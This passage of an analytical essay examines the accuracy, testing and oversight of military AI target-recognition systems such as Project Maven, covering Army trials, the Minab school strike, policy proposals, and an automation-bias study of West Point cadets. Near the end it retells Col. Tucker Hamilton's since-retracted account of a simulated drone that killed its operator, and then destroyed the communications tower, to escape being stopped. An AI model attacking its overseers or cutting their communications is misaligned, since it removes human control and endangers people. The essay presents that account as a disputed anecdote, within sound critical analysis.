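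The most recent information about the models concerns ships. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 it showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. This time the developers had prepared for a new environment before a war, which they had failed to do for Ukraine. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt tracking.

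Putting the models on drones has gone badly too. In the interview with Bateman, Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". Part of the trouble was organisational. The algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many different drones, and manufacturers preferred their own software. This is therefore not straightforward evidence about accuracy, but it does show that a system could be demonstrated successfully to a general and still be some way from a working weapon.

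### The Army's trials

The Army has been testing what it calls aided target recognition as part of a new command-and-control system. Its 4th Infantry Division tried the software in November 2025 in an exercise called Ivy Sting 2. In *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025), the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, says soldiers spent the previous week training the models on "hulks", old vehicles on the firing range that the Army uses for target practice. He says that when the software then identified a tank, the identification generated a fire mission, a request for artillery to shoot at it.

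Ellis said that the software performed well on single targets and that later tests would have it identify several at once. Going from one target to several was among the changes that made Simpson's program fail, so the Army was right to test it separately. But Ellis gave no accuracy figure, and the trial seems to have been easy. If the soldiers trained the models on the wrecks at that range and tested them on the same wrecks there a few days later, the models could have succeeded by learning what those wrecks and their surroundings looked like. The radar experiments with a single grassy site had the same weakness. A better test would use vehicles the models had never seen, on another range and preferably in different weather.

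### Measuring accuracy, and who does it

Testers need correctly labelled images to measure accuracy, and Maven had trouble getting them from the start. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent and who sometimes scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The project then moved to commercial firms, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, but problems remain. A model trained on bad labels learns the wrong thing, and if bad labels get into the test set, testers count its correct answers as mistakes.

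The 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven regularly and with real users, which is much better than a one-off demonstration. Its exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. But its commanders judged progress mainly by how efficiently the corps could find and engage targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. A team could achieve this with mediocre recognition models if its people caught the errors, and the efficiency figure would not show how many errors they caught.

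Outside checks have weakened since then. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of harm to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called in January 2026 for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed", and in March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven Smart System become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The developers and the units using the software, who both have reasons to want it to succeed, will therefore probably do more of the testing themselves, though none of this proves that any particular recognition model went into use untested.

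Simpson's main complaint was that the system was much more confident than it was accurate, which a test of accuracy alone would not reveal, however thorough. None of the published figures for Maven include the models' confidence in their answers, so it is impossible to say whether the 65-point gap in Simpson's test was unusual for military software.

### The school strike in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran, in February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military Times retold Simpson's story in the context of this strike, and a reader of the article could easily conclude that an overconfident algorithm had mistaken the school for a military building.

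The available reporting suggests that an outdated record led to the strike on the school. According to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), the building had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but it was listed online as a school and its playgrounds were visible in satellite images. The article quotes the technology historian Kevin Baker, who blamed people who "failed to update a database" and others who had built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. This is a commentator's judgement, not the finding of an official investigation. If he is right, the strike could have happened without a recognition model misreading an image, and retraining a model on more pictures of schools would not have corrected the record.

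Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. Manson compares the strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The embassy had moved, and some of the maps had not been updated. Someone had doubts and tried to telephone, but couldn't reach anyone in time. Manson thinks digitally connected systems could make such doubts much easier to raise. They could also turn a database error into a target faster, leaving less time for anyone to raise doubts.

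## What the story has been used to argue

Most people who cite Simpson by name are journalists and bloggers, and few of them build an argument on the story. The Slashdot post calls it a cautionary tale. The flyingpenguin post *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test* recommends the original article as evidence that the Air Force worries about "narrow definitions of success", which is a fair description of a program that did well only in perfect conditions.

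Livingstone comes closest to using the story in a policy dispute. The Air Force Times article on the Minab strike quotes Simpson just after reporting that Ukrainian drone companies leave the final strike decision to a human operator. Placed there, the anecdote supports keeping people in control of strikes, though Simpson doesn't draw that conclusion in any of his reported remarks.

Several policy papers make similar arguments from other cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for example, relies on Maven's failure in Ukraine and never mentions Simpson. None of these citations shows that his remarks changed a policy or a programme. People could still use the story as evidence for three quite different conclusions.

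### Better training data

Simpson himself concluded only that the program had the wrong training data and that the Air Force should carry on with target recognition. The radar experiments and the retraining of Maven's models for Ukraine support this view.

But the right images are often missing. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) compares the armed forces with the driverless-car company Waymo. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate, and nobody has anything similar for an unfamiliar battlefield. The manager of an Army project to supply trustworthy AI admitted in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. New data can also cause problems. When developers trained driverless cars on records of crashes, the cars learned to swerve so sharply that they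 crashed more often.

An enemy can also make good training data go out of date. Steckler describes inflatable and plywood decoys in Ukraine, cloaks that hide heat from thermal sensors, and reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare". Developers therefore have to keep updating the data, and they need some sign that an update is due, which Simpson's program did not give. Training on overhead images would probably have fixed its performance on overhead views, but the retrained program might have been just as confident about the next unfamiliar view.

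Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, takes the objection much further. Writing on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the lawyer argues that training data will never be perfect because no laboratory can anticipate every situation in war. If enemy fighters misuse one ambulance, for example, a system might start to treat all ambulances as legitimate targets. Training data will indeed never be perfect, but that shows only that some errors will remain. Whether those errors rule out the software depends on how many there are, what they lead to, and how often people make mistakes doing the same job.

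### Testing under the conditions of use

Simpson's story is partly a success, because somebody gave an experimental program data from a new sensor, checked its answers and found that its confidence was badly wrong. Nothing in the account suggests that the program had already helped to choose a real target. The story is therefore good evidence that armed forces should test such software under the conditions of its use before they field it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examines this need for the Air Force.

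Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing rather than eliminate it, and argues that deep cuts could discourage troops from adopting AI. Maven's first users in Somalia, for example, gave up on the software after it kept failing.

ARI proposes that an AI system be required to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The developer would also have to supply a model card, a standard document that describes the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it is unsuitable for. A card for Simpson's program might have shown that the developers had trained it on slanting views of single missiles from one sensor and that nobody had validated it on anything else. An officer who read that card would have had good reason to distrust the program's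 results on overhead views, however high its confidence.

The proposal's five standards do not include calibration, so a developer could report accuracy in detail and leave out the figure that worried Simpson most. Developers also cannot test for every future theatre before winning a contract. A card for Maven's models in early 2022 would have had to list Ukraine as unvalidated, and a strict rule against unvalidated uses would have blocked the deployment in which engineers collected the images and repaired the models. A workable rule would need to allow supervised use while testing continued.

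Enforcement could be difficult too. In a Brennan Center report, *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) point out that many of these systems are proprietary, and question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to check them. Viveros Álvarez adds that a published success rate may mislead when a system keeps learning from new data. Simpson's case suggests that a success rate can become useless even if the software stays the same and only the sensor changes.

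### Human judgement before a strike

In its April 2026 paper, ARI argues that machine-learning software should not attack people without a human decision. ARI reasons from the kind of failure Simpson described, saying that software trained in one environment will give confident, wrong answers in another, and that neither the software nor its operator can reliably detect these errors in time.

ARI cites a 2025 paper by Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications*. ARI uses it to explain distribution shift and to support the claim that AI-enabled weapons are a new category whose risks need their own rules.

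ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must react instantly would be exempt. The law would make human approval the default and require anyone who wanted to remove it to justify doing so.

The five-second window is the weakest part of the proposal. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task is rather different from identifying a missile launcher. ARI also describes a Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds to decide when it shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, and says that at such speeds the difference between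 manual and automatic control becomes meaningless. By that standard, five seconds is too short. ARI concedes that the window is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and a display that shows why the software made its recommendation.

A second Patriot accident in the same war suggests that a required human step can also fail. After the Tornado incident, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person had to act before they could fire. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged a friendly aircraft.

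Simpson's story supports ARI's premise better than its conclusion. His program labelled objects, and nothing in the Defense One article suggests that it could fire a weapon or choose what to attack. The five-second rule would not have applied to it. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets and from autonomous weapons, and argue that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. Some of the criticism of Simpson's program does apply to autonomous weapons, because a weapon that relied on the same recognition software would be subject to the same errors. How much harm those errors caused would depend on the rest of the weapon and on the people supervising it.

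### Whether a reviewer would catch the errors

A common reply to stories like Simpson's is that a person will check the software's answers. People sometimes rely on automated advice more than it deserves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured this bias in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers picked people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

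Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice was right. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

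| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were clearly harder to mislead than the public. They were also much better at the task, while the public did little better than guessing during practice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, and a difference remained, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it. They suggest that military education and training in AI are a likely cause, but they did not test this.

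The figures of about 45% probably overstate how much good advice both groups wasted. Kahn and colleagues say they looked for advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the 516 trials they counted for the cadets nearly equal the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). If they counted every such round, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

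The experiment gives some support to the idea that trained reviewers catch most errors when they can see the evidence themselves. It is less reassuring about a program like Simpson's, because participants made up their minds before seeing any advice, whereas an analyst who opens an image already labeled "launcher, 90%" sees the software's answer first. The experiment also didn't test whether participants would notice an aircraft that the AI had missed.

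The cadets' response to confidence is the most relevant result. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be sensible if the description were a guide to accuracy, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. A program that reports 90% confidence and is right 25% of the time would mislead the people who pay most attention to confidence.

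A good record could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Simpson's program "performed well" until the sensor changed, so an analyst who had worked with it for months might have had little reason to doubt it that day.

### The cost of moving slowly

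The Pentagon's leaders see delay as the greater danger. In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Steckler quotes, Defense Secretary Hegseth tells the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. ARI says the department has judged that moving slowly is worse than adopting AI before it has fully settled questions of safety and reliability.

The argument for this is serious. Steckler thinks that using autonomous drones to full effect would require new doctrine, training and supply chains, and that a war with China might not leave time to develop them. According to an official Steckler cites, image recognition raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. Steckler also points out that the bombing of Iran, despite its scale, had produced few good strategic results.

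None of this is a strong reason to skip a test like Simpson's, which requires some labelled images from the new sensor and someone to check the answers. The delay would be short compared with the twelve years Steckler says the Army took to replace its fitness test.

Maven's supporters also argue that algorithms could prevent human mistakes. Even ARI calls Maven the clearest example of automation that reduces analysts' errors, but it gives no source for this, and the nearest footnote is to a 2016 study, from the year before Maven began. Kahn and colleagues offer a better example from an older system. By their account, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

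### The missing human baseline

Simpson never said how well people did on the same images. If trained analysts could identify 95% of the overhead missiles, a program that managed 25% was useless for the job. If they managed only 30%, because the new sensor produced blurred or unfamiliar pictures, the program was nearly as accurate as they were and only its confidence was too high. The best-known comparison for Maven, 84% for soldiers and about 60% for the software, doesn't settle this because it concerns tanks and different images. A baseline for Simpson's test should also include the analysts' confidence, since people who are right 30% of the time and know it are much safer to rely on than software that is right 25% of the time and reports 90% confidence.

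Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as the standard for military AI. They argue that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures, and that engineers should judge it, like other dangerous technology, against a limit on harm that society has accepted. Their model is a proposal by the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about one death per 10,000 people per year.

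They are right that "better than a person" doesn't mean safe. But if an air force rejects the software, a person will usually do the work instead, and that person's errors count too. A commander needs to know both error rates and how many decisions each would make. Suppose analysts are wrong about 10% of 100 targets a day, and software is wrong about 2% of 5,000. The software has a lower error rate but makes 100 mistakes a day instead of 10. Viveros Álvarez likewise warns that even a low margin of error could put thousands of civilians at risk.

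### Two better-known stories

People who warn about military AI often tell two other stories. In the older one, researchers train a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It works perfectly until someone realises that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. The details vary between tellings, and nobody has produced a report of the original experiment, so it may never have happened.

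The other story comes from Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a London conference in May 2023, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. When its operator withheld permission to strike, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

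Simpson's account is stronger than the tank story because it has a named speaker, an approximate date and direct quotations published within days. These count for less, though, because Hamilton's account had them too and did not describe a real test. Simpson spoke of the test as something that had happened, mentioned two sensors and gave two figures, and no correction has come to light. But Hamilton's correction followed intense press attention, which Simpson's remarks never received, so the lack of a correction is only weak evidence for Simpson's account.

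The laboratory experiments make Simpson's account easy to believe, but they can't confirm that the test happened as he described. The tank story is technically plausible too, because Shaya's network could usually identify a vehicle from the strip of ground around it.

Simpson's account still lacks a second source. A test report, or one of the people who ran the test, could confirm the two figures and fill in the missing details.
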